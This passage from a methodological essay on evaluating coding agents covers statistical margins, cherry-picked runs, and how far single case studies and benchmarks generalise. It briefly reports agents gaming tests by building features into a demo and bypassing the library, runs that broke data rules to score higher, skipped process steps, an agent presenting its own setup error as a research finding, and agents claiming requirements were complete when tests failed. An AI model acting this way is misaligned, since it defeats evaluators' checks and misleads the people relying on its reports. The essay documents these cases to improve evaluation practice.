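| 200 runs on one project | √(625/1 + 400/200) | 25.0 points |
| 4 runs on each of 5 projects | √(625/5 + 400/20) | 12.0 points |
| 1 run on each of 20 projects | √(625/20 + 400/20) | 7.2 points |

Doing ten times as many runs on the same project barely reduces the error in the estimate, but spreading 20 runs over 20 projects cuts it by more than two thirds.

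A researcher with only one project can't estimate the between-project term. The researcher could use the 20 runs to estimate the 20-point spread between runs, but not to tell whether projects differ by 5 points, 25 or 40. A standard error of 20/√20, or 4.5 points, would be correct for this project, but a reader could easily assume it covered others. Ma and colleagues' 18 runs all used one data table, so they can't be used to estimate how much the results would differ with another kind of software. Rebuilding the C compiler 20 times would have the same limitation. Any claim about other projects would need support beyond these statistics.

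A handful of projects gives only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between projects. If ten projects show a standard deviation of 25 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 17 to 46, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

The formula also assumes that the projects are a random sample of the kind the researcher cares about, but most researchers choose projects because they are available, popular or difficult. The margin of error applies only to projects like those sampled, just as the rule of three for random tests applies only to the kind of input sampled. Extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of projects.

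### More tasks or more runs?

If adding tasks requires no extra resources, it is best to use each of a fixed number of runs on a different task. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks.

Good tasks are expensive, however, because somebody has to write them and check their tests. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per task as

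√((within-task variance × cost of a task) / (between-task variance × cost of a run)).

With the invented figures above, if preparing a project costs as much as 25 runs, this gives √(400 × 25 / 625) = 4 runs per project.

In their own data, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin for new problems by only 14% for the median model, because about 80% of problems gave the same result in all five runs. They still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, because with only one run a researcher can't tell how much of the variation is due to chance, and so can't work out the margin for the fixed set of tasks. Chance may also affect results more in long agent tasks than in short programs written in one reply, which is another reason to measure it.

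### Compare agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a researcher can compare their scores task by task instead of comparing only their averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these paired comparisons. They are usually more precise because a hard task tends to lower both agents' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks once each:

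| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A passes** | 56 | 14 |
| **Agent A fails** | 4 | 26 |

Agent A scores 70% and Agent B 60% on the same 100 tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a margin of about 8 points on the 10-point difference, so the interval excludes zero. If they had attempted different sets of 100 tasks, the margin would be about 13 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test uses only the 18 tasks on which the agents disagree, of which A solved 14 and B solved 4, and it supports the same conclusion as the paired interval. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time.

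When each task has several runs, the researcher should average each agent's runs on a task before subtracting one agent's average from the other's. Otherwise the repeated runs count as extra tasks.

Pairing can't make up for having too few tasks. In Real-SWE, Fable 5.1 passed four more runs than GPT-6 Astra in the Codex scaffold (31 to 27), but all four could have come from a single task. A simple test is to count the tasks on which each agent did better. With ten tasks and no ties, one agent would have to do better on at least nine to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Larger studies often can't tell close competitors apart either. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on 99 problems, and a paired analysis could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

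More runs help if the question is only which agent does better on a fixed set of tasks. A common approximation is that each agent needs 16*s*²/*d*² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d*, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical *s* of 1.5 points for a full run of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 9 full runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, which is 36,000 task attempts across both agents.

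A team that compares agents on one task of its own can pick the weaker one if it runs each only a few times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, using three scaffolds, two models and 52 runs of each combination. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107. In a comparison of two scaffolds with the same model and three runs each, the weaker scaffold would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

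### The best of many runs

Chance variation also makes it easy to inflate a score by choosing which run to report. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs can be expected to score about 2.3 points above the agent's true average. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold averaged 23.9%, but its ten scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team could report a 5-point improvement between two identical versions by publishing the lowest score for the old one and the highest for the new one.

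Researchers can report results selectively without meaning to, for example by trying several prompts and publishing only the most successful. A published program may likewise be the best of many attempts, so a case study should state how many attempts there were and what happened to the rest.

Choosing the run with the highest score can also mean choosing one that cheated. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs. Excluding those runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the spread between the six averages.

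Picking the best of several attempts is sensible for someone who just wants a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a team that makes three attempts, rejects any that break the rules and keeps the one with the best score on the evaluation file. On flights that the agents had never seen, the median score rose from 0.741 for one attempt to 0.749. The chosen program needs a score on fresh data because its high score on the evaluation file may be partly luck. Even then, the score reflects three attempts and a selection step, so a researcher shouldn't compare it with another agent's single attempt.

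The simplest protection is to decide in advance which runs will count, as with decisions to repeat or exclude runs. For example, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, published the result of its official benchmark run even though Claude Fable 5.1 had done better in preliminary runs, completing around 95% of the tasks. The project attributes the lower official score to bad luck, but the preliminary runs may equally have been lucky, and it is hard to tell with three runs per task.

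## Decide what a single case can show

A researcher can't learn how an agent would do on other projects by running it again on the same one. Generalising from a single case takes a different kind of argument, and social scientists have developed several.

### Generalise to a theory

Robert Yin, who wrote a standard textbook on case studies, says that they generalise as experiments do, "to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes" (quoted on the website BetterEvaluation). The researcher uses the case to support or challenge a claim about how something happens, then argues that the claim also holds in other situations with the relevant conditions. Yin calls this analytic generalisation, as distinct from statistical generalisation, which uses a sample to estimate how often something happens.

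The data-table study suits this approach. One theory that fits its results is that if an agent works from tests that run on a demo instead of the product, it may build the features into the demo. The theory applies to any product that people test through a separate page or program, but not to a command-line tool that the tests run directly. It doesn't include an estimate of how often this happens.

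How widely a theory applies depends on how common its conditions are. In *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, Bennett (2022) imagines a voter who chose candidate B although every standard theory predicted a vote for A. The voter's reason is that B is a sister-in-law, which explains this vote but applies to very few other voters. Darwin's theory of natural selection drew on observations of several bird species, but its conditions hold for all living things.

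In *Guidelines for conducting and reporting case study research in software engineering*, Runeson and Höst (2009) adapted these methods to software. They expect a case study to combine several kinds of evidence, and they warn that it will never give statistically significant conclusions. They also exclude studies of "toy programs", because a case must have a real-life context. The C compiler is much too large to be a toy, but Carlini had it built to test a model's limits, not because anyone needed it. It therefore provides little evidence about how users, deadlines or changing requirements affect agent-built software.

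### Critical cases

We can learn a lot about other cases from one well-chosen case. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. The clinic picked one workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling many. If workers had brain damage even there, workers at less careful firms probably had it too. Flyvbjerg calls such a workplace a critical case.

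This reasoning works in only one direction, because if the clinic had found no brain damage at the model firm, it would have learned little about the careless ones. Bennett similarly says that a theory gains little support from succeeding in an easy case, but needs narrower limits if it fails there.

Critical cases are hard to recognise in advance. Flyvbjerg studied urban planning in the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there. He reasoned that if powerful interests could override it in Aalborg, they could probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he realised that Aalborg's business lobby was also unusually strong, so he could no longer assume that powerful interests elsewhere could override planning too.

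The C compiler raises the same difficulty. The agents that wrote it had excellent tests and a trusted compiler to compare theirs with, yet they left basic defects in it. It isn't clear from this whether agents would leave more defects in other programs or fewer. Weaker tests may let more defects through, but C has many intricate rules, and a simpler program offers fewer opportunities for mistakes.

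### What one success or failure establishes

| Claim | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do this under the stated conditions | Established | Still open |
| An agent always does this under the stated conditions | Still open | Refuted |
| An agent usually does this under the stated conditions | Weak support | Weak evidence against |

The stated conditions are part of the claim. Sixteen agents using Opus 4.6, with Carlini's tests and GCC for comparison, built a compiler that can compile Linux. The project doesn't show that one agent could build the compiler, or that sixteen could build it without GCC.

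A failure is less conclusive. Carlini tried hard to get Opus 4.6 to write the part of the compiler that produces the code for starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The compiled code took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32. A different prompt or a larger budget might have worked. Carlini had also given the compiler project to earlier models. Opus 4.5 built a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Within months, Opus 4.6 built one that could, so the earlier failure didn't show a lasting limit on coding agents.

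One failure is enough to refute a claim that something always happens. Flyvbjerg compares this to finding a black swan after someone has said that all swans are white, and argues that case studies are good for finding such counterexamples because researchers examine each case closely. In the data-table study, one run got a full score although the library was unused, which refutes the idea that a full score means the library works.

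A single success or failure doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts will sometimes succeed on its first attempt.

### Failed attempts that nobody publishes

The problem is worse if people publish only their successes. Suppose 20 teams each ask agents for an ambitious program, and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only the successful teams write about their projects, readers won't see the failures. Bennett warns of a similar problem in studies of successful companies. In a large group, some companies do well by chance for years, then fall back towards the average after researchers have explained their success.

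Carlini reports the weaker results of earlier models and his own failed attempts to improve the compiler, which many similar accounts would leave out. He doesn't say whether he started the project with Opus 4.6 more than once. One success is enough to show that agents can build a compiler, but estimating how often they would succeed requires knowing the number of attempts.

### Projects that are impressive and easy to test

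Runeson and Höst point out that researchers often choose cases because they are available. Carlini chose his deliberately, looking for something that models could "just barely achieve". A C compiler is impressive, but it has a published standard, large test suites and several good competitors. An agent building a payroll system from a manager's vague description would have none of these.

The compiler's success therefore supports claims about other large programs with exact specifications and plenty of tests. It is much weaker evidence about smaller programs with unclear requirements, even though they look easier. A researcher has to choose a case with unclear requirements to find out about those.

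### Human help

Carlini wrote that the agents worked without "active human intervention". He built their tests and scripts, decided on parts of the compiler's design, and gave some agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the program's structure. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader who objected that an engineer still had to keep redesigning the tests and find workarounds when all the agents got stuck.

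Hours of work would only partly measure this help. Downloading a public test suite might take an afternoon, and any team could do it. The script that mixed files from GCC and the agents' compiler may not have taken much longer to write, but all sixteen agents had been stuck without it. A better record would list every change a person made to the instructions, tests or environment, and the problem that led to it. Even then, repeating the project without a particular kind of help is the only direct way to find out how much that help mattered.

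### Similar programs in the training data

Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. In ordinary software development, the phrase means the programmers haven't seen the code they are replacing, but Claude had probably seen a lot of compiler code in training. Regehr raised the same point about Codex, which fixed the bugs he found, and added that modern models seem very good at translating ideas from one programming language to another. Some of the people InfoQ quotes thought the agents had simply reproduced code from their training data.

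An agent without internet access can still remember a solution. Relying on memory limits the kinds of software to which the success applies, though it doesn't make the compiler less useful, and a human compiler writer would also know existing compilers. One test would be to ask for a compiler for an invented language with unusual rules. If the agents did about as well, their memory of particular compilers would matter less than the critics think.

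### Builders who judge their own work

Carlini works for the company that makes Claude, so he had a reason to present the project favourably. He did list its weaknesses, including code that was reasonable but well below an expert's standard. He also wrote that the project cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but this is a guess because nobody wrote the same compiler by hand for comparison.

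Publishing the code did more for the project's credibility than Carlini's own assessment could. It let Regehr and others find defects that Carlini hadn't mentioned, and Regehr's repairs gave the compiler's supporters better evidence.

Flyvbjerg denies that case studies are especially likely to confirm what the researcher already believes. He cites several case researchers who say their cases forced them to change their minds. This isn't strong evidence, because researchers who failed to notice their own bias wouldn't report it. He also quotes a more practical remedy from Darwin, who immediately wrote down every fact that contradicted his conclusions because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. A person who builds software with an agent could likewise record each failure and human correction immediately.

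### Models that change within months

A case study of an agent may be out of date by the time it is published. Its successes usually stay informative longer than its failures, because a newer model can often do what an older one did, while the next release may remove a limit. The compiler is still evidence that agents could build such a program in early 2026, but its missing parts are weak evidence about what agents can do now.

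A finding about the cause of an error can still apply to later models if the cause remains. A better model may make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but running a test suite on a demo still won't show whether the library works.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, the company Cursor announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). One of Cursor's engineers told Goldman that he wouldn't replace Chrome with it.

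Two days after Cursor's blog post, a critic wrote on emsh.cat (2026) that they couldn't find a version of the code that compiled cleanly. A forum user, nindalf, quoted Truell as saying that the browser's rendering engine was "from-scratch" and included a custom JavaScript engine, then listed existing libraries that the project used to read HTML and CSS and run JavaScript.

*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with the engineer who ran the project. Lin showed the browser loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, so at least one version worked, though slowly and with JavaScript turned off. He had allowed agents to save code with small errors, because requiring every version to compile would have held up other agents. An agent had added the JavaScript library to avoid waiting for other agents to finish theirs. Lin hadn't told the agents which parts to write themselves,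 and he agreed that perhaps they should have written some of the parts they used libraries for.

"From scratch" was therefore too strong. But nindalf also overstated the case by calling the browser just an existing one "with extra steps", because a list of libraries doesn't show how much of the work they do. To find out, a researcher could disable the agents' own layout code and see whether pages still display. It is also hard for researchers to tell when a feature started working if most versions don't run.

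Part of the dispute was about which claim the browser was meant to support. Lin wanted to learn how to coordinate many agents, and at the peak he ran about 2,000 at once. A browser that loads a few pages is reasonable evidence that such a system can make progress for a week. It is weaker evidence that agents can build a browser by themselves, because Lin developed the system and the browser together over several runs. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, but he could change things between runs.

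The critic then built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's. The smaller browser displays HTML and CSS without outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system for text and images. So a basic browser doesn't require thousands of agents. But the critic directed the agent's work, and the two browsers may differ in how many pages they display correctly, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

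Carlini was clearer about what his compiler borrowed. He disclosed that it called GCC to compile part of Linux, and that he had used GCC's tools for the last steps of building the program in his demonstration video. Outsiders could also measure how often the compiler failed with public test suites. Such suites exist for browsers too, and Willison had earlier called them "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Readers would have learned more from a score on one of them than from a few successful page loads.

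### A developer's study of her own project

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a program that helps teachers grade exams. Weber built it with Claude, without writing any code by hand. The first version took three working days, and she used it to grade an exam taken by 27 students. Unlike the compiler and the browser, the program met an existing need.

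By July 2026 the program had about 9,000 lines of code and 804 tests. Its most serious defect made changes to one exam appear in another. Several hundred tests passed despite this defect, which a person found while using the program. Claude also skipped steps in the process Weber had designed. On one day, only 5 of 39 code changes came with the required written specification. After she blocked Claude from changing the main code directly, 22 of 27 changes did. The paper concludes that when code is easy to produce, reliable evaluation becomes the main limit on progress.

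The paper is unusually careful about which findings should transfer. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she could judge a new version within minutes. Her project is therefore a best case for the speed of development, and the paper warns that other teams shouldn't expect equally large gains. It treats the project as a hard test of the claim about evaluation. If evaluation held back a project whose developer was also the expert, it should also hold back projects in which the expert is somebody else. The clinic used the same reasoning.

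The argument about evaluation has a weakness, because by the paper's own account Weber's judgement was easy to get and the main problem was that nobody used it at the right moments. Developers who work alone may be more likely to skip a check, since they have no colleagues to insist on it. If so, skipped checks were more likely to turn up in this project than in a team's. Evaluation may also limit projects whose experts are expensive or slow to reply, but the reason would be different, and Weber's project provides no test of it.

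Weber also evaluated her own work, and Claude drafted the paper under her direction before the authors edited it. Weber and colleagues reduce this problem by linking each incident to the project's records, so outsiders can check that the reported incidents happened. Outsiders can't easily tell, however, whether the authors overlooked others.

Weber then built a second program using the stricter process from the start, and the earlier failures didn't recur. The paper says this supports its findings but doesn't replicate them, because both programs had the same developer and assistant.

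### Whether a mechanism needs many runs

Ma and colleagues defend the small size of their data-table study by arguing that "Mechanism does not require large N", where N is the number of cases. They say that something observed cleanly in one controlled setting is already a finding, and cite both Flyvbjerg and Runeson and Höst in support. Their argument works for only one of the two mechanisms in their study.

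A single case can show what made the tests pass, because finished software doesn't change from one day to the next. In one run, disabling the library's resizing code had no effect on the tests. That was enough to show that a demo can earn a full score while bypassing the library.

Why the agents built such demos is harder to establish. Ma and colleagues say that using the tests led the agents to do so, which is a claim about the difference between runs with and without access to the tests. The fault appeared in 7 of the 12 runs with access and in none of the 6 without. If access made no difference, all seven faulty runs would fall in the group with access only about 2.5% of the time. But the comparison is unfair because the agents without access built no demos.

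The fairer comparison is of missing library code, which occurred in 3 of 12 runs in one group and none of 6 in the other. A split like that would happen by chance 27% of the time. The theory is plausible, but this comparison needs more runs.

Flyvbjerg's example of a decisive single case is a piece of lead and a feather falling at the same speed in a vacuum. One trial could settle the question because there was good reason to expect the same result every time. Coding agents are less consistent. Two of Claude's runs had identical instructions and scores, but one used its library throughout and the other mostly bypassed it. A researcher who had seen only one of them could have concluded that Claude uses its library or that it mostly doesn't, depending on the run.

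Even strong evidence for how a fault arises doesn't show how common it is. Flyvbjerg, who defends single-case studies, says that large samples are essential for finding out how widespread something is. With access to the tests, GPT-5.5 showed the fault in 5 of 6 runs and Claude in 2 of 6. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are wide, at about 44% to 97% for GPT-5.5 and 10% to 70% for Claude. They apply to only one task and combine runs from two versions of the instructions.

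### What replication would add

Runeson and Höst describe two ways to replicate a case study. A literal replication uses a case that should give the same result, while a theoretical replication uses one that should give a different result for a reason known in advance.

To replicate the compiler project literally, we would give Opus 4.6 the same instructions and tests. Ten attempts at about $20,000 each would cost about $200,000. If all ten succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was above 74%, because a lower rate would produce ten successes in a row less than 5% of the time. That rate would apply only to this model building this program with Carlini's help. Another team would also have to run the project to show that its success didn't depend on something Carlini did but left out of his account.

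Theoretical replications are better for testing an explanation. If agents bypass a library because the tests run on their own demo, they should stop bypassing it when the evaluator supplies a fixed demo that calls the library. If they still leave features out of the library, the explanation is incomplete. For the compiler, a researcher could remove the script that mixes in files compiled with GCC. If the script was essential, the agents should get stuck compiling Linux again.

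Ma and colleagues suggest repeating their study with other agents, other kinds of product and less informative test results. A command-line program would be useful because the tests can run the product itself, so there would be no separate demo for the features to end up in.

According to Yin, similar results from independent cases also greatly strengthen a generalisation from a single case. Rinard's Axon compiler is a partial example, since it also had basic defects that random tests exposed and a few repairs removed. But Axon is another compiler that Claude wrote, so the agreement may not extend to other models or other kinds of software. A payroll system built by a different company's agent would be a more demanding test.

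A collection of published cases doesn't give a rate either, because ten successes may have come from ten attempts or from two hundred. But if researchers choose the projects before knowing the results, a few cases can rule out extreme rates. If a fault affected only 10% of projects, the chance of finding it in all of three randomly picked projects would be one in a thousand.

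## Choose between a case study and a benchmark

Carlini's C compiler cost just under $20,000 to build with Claude Opus 4.6. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 whole programs, reports an average cost of $11.38 per run with the same model. The same money would pay for about 1,750 of these runs, or almost nine attempts at each program. A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between learning a lot about one program and a little about many.

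### How ProgramBench works

The researchers started with open-source projects that produce a runnable program. For each project, an agent compiled the program, then removed the source code and kept the user documentation. The agent under test gets the program and the documentation and has to write new code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. It can run the original but can't read its machine code, and it has no internet access. The projects range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million. They include tinycc, a small C compiler, and zstd, which uses the compression format from Luu's experiment.

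Another agent wrote the hidden tests. It ran the original program on many inputs, recorded the results, and kept adding tests for lines of code that no test had reached. The researchers discarded any test that the original program ever failed or that a dummy program passed, which left a median of 770 tests per program.

None of the nine models produced a rebuilt program that passed all its tests. The best of them in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed is useful only for comparing models, because even one failed test can reveal a basic flaw. But the lack of a perfect score doesn't show that every rebuilt program was useless, because passing every test is a strict standard when there are so many. A program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all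 only 46% of the time.

The researchers' own audit found no test that used an undocumented command or option, although critics have called the benchmark impossible. An agent can also run the original program to see what any input should produce, but it has to think of trying that input.

The rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median of 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The tests can't show whether the shorter versions would be harder to maintain. A researcher could find out by asking programmers to add a feature to a few of them.

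### The same hours on one program, ten or two hundred

In an invented example, a researcher has 200 hours of reviewers' time, and 30% of agent-built programs have a certain hidden fault. When reviewers spend one hour on a program with the fault, they notice it 5% of the time. They notice it 60% of the time in 20 hours, and always in 200 hours.

| Design | Chance of finding the fault at least once | Average share of programs in which reviewers find it |
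|---|---|---|
| 1 program for 200 hours | 30% | 30%, but any one study gives 0% or 100% |
| 10 programs for 20 hours each | 86% | 18% |
| 200 programs for 1 hour each | 95% | 1.5% |

The broadest study is the most likely to show that the fault exists, but it makes the fault look 20 times rarer than it is. If an hour per program were never enough to notice the fault, the study would miss it even with 200 programs.

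The researcher could correct the 1.5% by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers miss. But if the researcher planted 40, reviewers would find only about two of them in one-hour reviews, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 1% to 17%. The corrected share of faulty programs could then be anything from 9% to 100%. With 20 hours per program, the same correction gives 24% to 40%. That range is too narrow because it doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling only ten programs.

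The two designs also differ in other ways:

| | Case study | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | One or a few | Dozens to thousands |
| Search for defects | Tests, random inputs, reviewers and repair history | Usually fixed tests only |
| Realism | Can include real users and changing requests | Usually a fixed request with no users |
| Comparing agents | Weak, unless other agents repeat the project | Good, if the agents have the same resources |
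| Ageing | New models soon overcome old limits, but findings about causes can last | New models can attempt the same tasks, but scores near 100% stop separating them |

Whether benchmark scores can be compared depends on how people run the benchmark. In *OpenCollab* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 58% and 65% on SWE-Bench Pro across four existing scaffolds. A reader who compares two models' scores from different papers could mistake a difference caused by the scaffolds for a difference between the models.

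*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists scores that show how a benchmark can become less useful over time. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% and 96.0%. Both scores are well above 83.6%, which would be the highest legitimate score if nobody could pass the tasks OpenAI found faulty. On NL2Repo, where agents build a whole code library from a written description, the same models scored 56.8% and 75.3%. Comparing them only on SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, would miss this difference.

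### Tasks chosen because they are easy to grade

Benchmark designers pick convenient tasks because they need tasks that software can grade, so benchmarks share a weakness that critics often find in case studies, where the researcher picks a convenient project. FeatureBench, for example, makes a task by deleting code from a working project and asking the agent to restore the missing feature. It deletes only code that the project's tests run, and at least ten tests must fail once that code is gone. This excludes features with few tests, no matter how often programmers have to build them.

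*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares FeatureBench with four other benchmarks, 2,487 tasks in all. Two of the others, FeatBench and FEA-Bench, also test agents on adding features. FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions, while FEA-Bench includes changes that add functions or classes and gives the agent their names. Scores on these three benchmarks therefore measure performance on different kinds of work.

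The researchers measured three properties of each task's reference solution: how widely it spreads across the project, how much code it adds compared with what it removes, and how central the changed code is to the rest of the program. One of their measures of spread is

*H* = −(1 / log₂ *n*) × Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*,

where *n* is the number of changed files and *pₖ* is the share of changed lines in file *k*. A change split evenly between two files scores 1, and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. An even split across ten files also scores 1, so the researchers used it alongside a count of the directories involved.

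Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three properties. Across six combinations of model and scaffold, agents tended to succeed on changes that were less spread out and affected code that was less central. So a benchmark of small local fixes may make an agent look better than it would be for a team that mostly changes code the rest of its program depends on. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that teams measure their own completed changes in the same way and choose benchmark tasks that resemble them.

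Agents may also be better at tasks that are easy to grade. METR found that agents did better on MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, than on METR's own tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes two possible reasons from METR: MirrorCode's tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar tasks. If either is right, a high score on MirrorCode is weak evidence that an agent can build a payroll system from a manager's vague description.

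Selection can also lower scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* selected its final 100 tasks because they were hard for current models. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, earned 67.3% of the available credit, but that isn't an estimate of how it would do on engineers' requests in general. Choosing easily graded tasks probably raises scores, but this may not cancel out the effect of choosing hard ones.

### Passing most tests and finishing few jobs

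*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) is a benchmark designed to be more realistic. An agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), the agent starts with a briefing of about 200 words, and the requirements for each assignment are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent has to ask for the requirements, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note.

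The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments. Some gap is inevitable because completing an assignment means meeting all its requirements. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would meet all six only 6% of the time (0.63⁶).

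A second experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. When GPT-6 Astra received the full requirements at the start, the share of tests it passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but its rate of complete success didn't change. Under the simple model of six independent requirements, complete success should have risen to about 24% (0.79⁶). The extra information evidently helped the agent get further on assignments it still couldn't finish.

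The trajectories show several places where work went wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering. Tests failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete.

The 63% may matter to a team that plans to finish the work itself, though it doesn't show how long finishing would take. A team that wants to hand over whole assignments needs the lower figure, the rate of complete success. But complete success is a poor measure for ranking agents when it is so rare, since one more success by Opus 5.5 would have produced a tie.

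*Take It From Here* (2026), in which agents take over ongoing projects, has the same difficulty. Six combinations of model and scaffold delivered everything required in 11 of 222 cases with the full project history, and in 6 of 222 with a history filtered for relevance. The filter may have removed something useful, but counts this small are weak evidence of that. It makes sense to report partial scores to compare agents, and complete success to judge whether anyone could delegate the work.

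### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave agents real tasks and judged the results personally. The agents failed every task. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded the test to six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against Epoch's standards for its employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

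They add that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A test that only checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have missed this mistake.

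Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but their scores differed by 17 points when their work was graded by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the employee standard. A manager comparing only their index scores would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.2.

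An index can hide such a difference by averaging different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone.

The 17-point gap is uncertain because hand grading limits the number of tasks. Suppose the exercise had 11 tasks and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 17 points, so the lead would be barely distinguishable from chance. The tasks also come from one employer. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average covers only work that models haven't mastered and would understate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

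### Field studies

A field study, which follows people at their normal work, measures what happens when a whole company starts using agents. Neither a case study of a program nor a benchmark shows this.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Early users of AI had already been unusually productive, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant.

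For example, if a developer goes from 10 to 14 pull requests a month while those colleagues go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 1.4/1.2, or an increase of about 17%. The actual increase was about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with continued use. The company approached its target in the tenth month.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverts and later repairs stayed flat, which is reassuring, but somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and reviewers had less time for each one.

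The study of 802 developers provides a lot of evidence about this company, but it is still a case study of one company, as He et al. acknowledge. The company put no limit on AI use and encouraged experiments, so they treat the result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

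*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers across many organisations, using a different measure, and found a less impressive result. By the time developers had adopted autonomous agents, they were making 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But MIT Sloan reports that they started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use of apps didn't rise.

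Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To illustrate, let *A* be AI effort and *H* human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. The standard formula for output is then

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

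If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Output can't rise by more than 26%, however large *A* becomes. This calculation assumes that *A* and *H* are equally important, but it shows how a huge increase in code could produce few extra releases.

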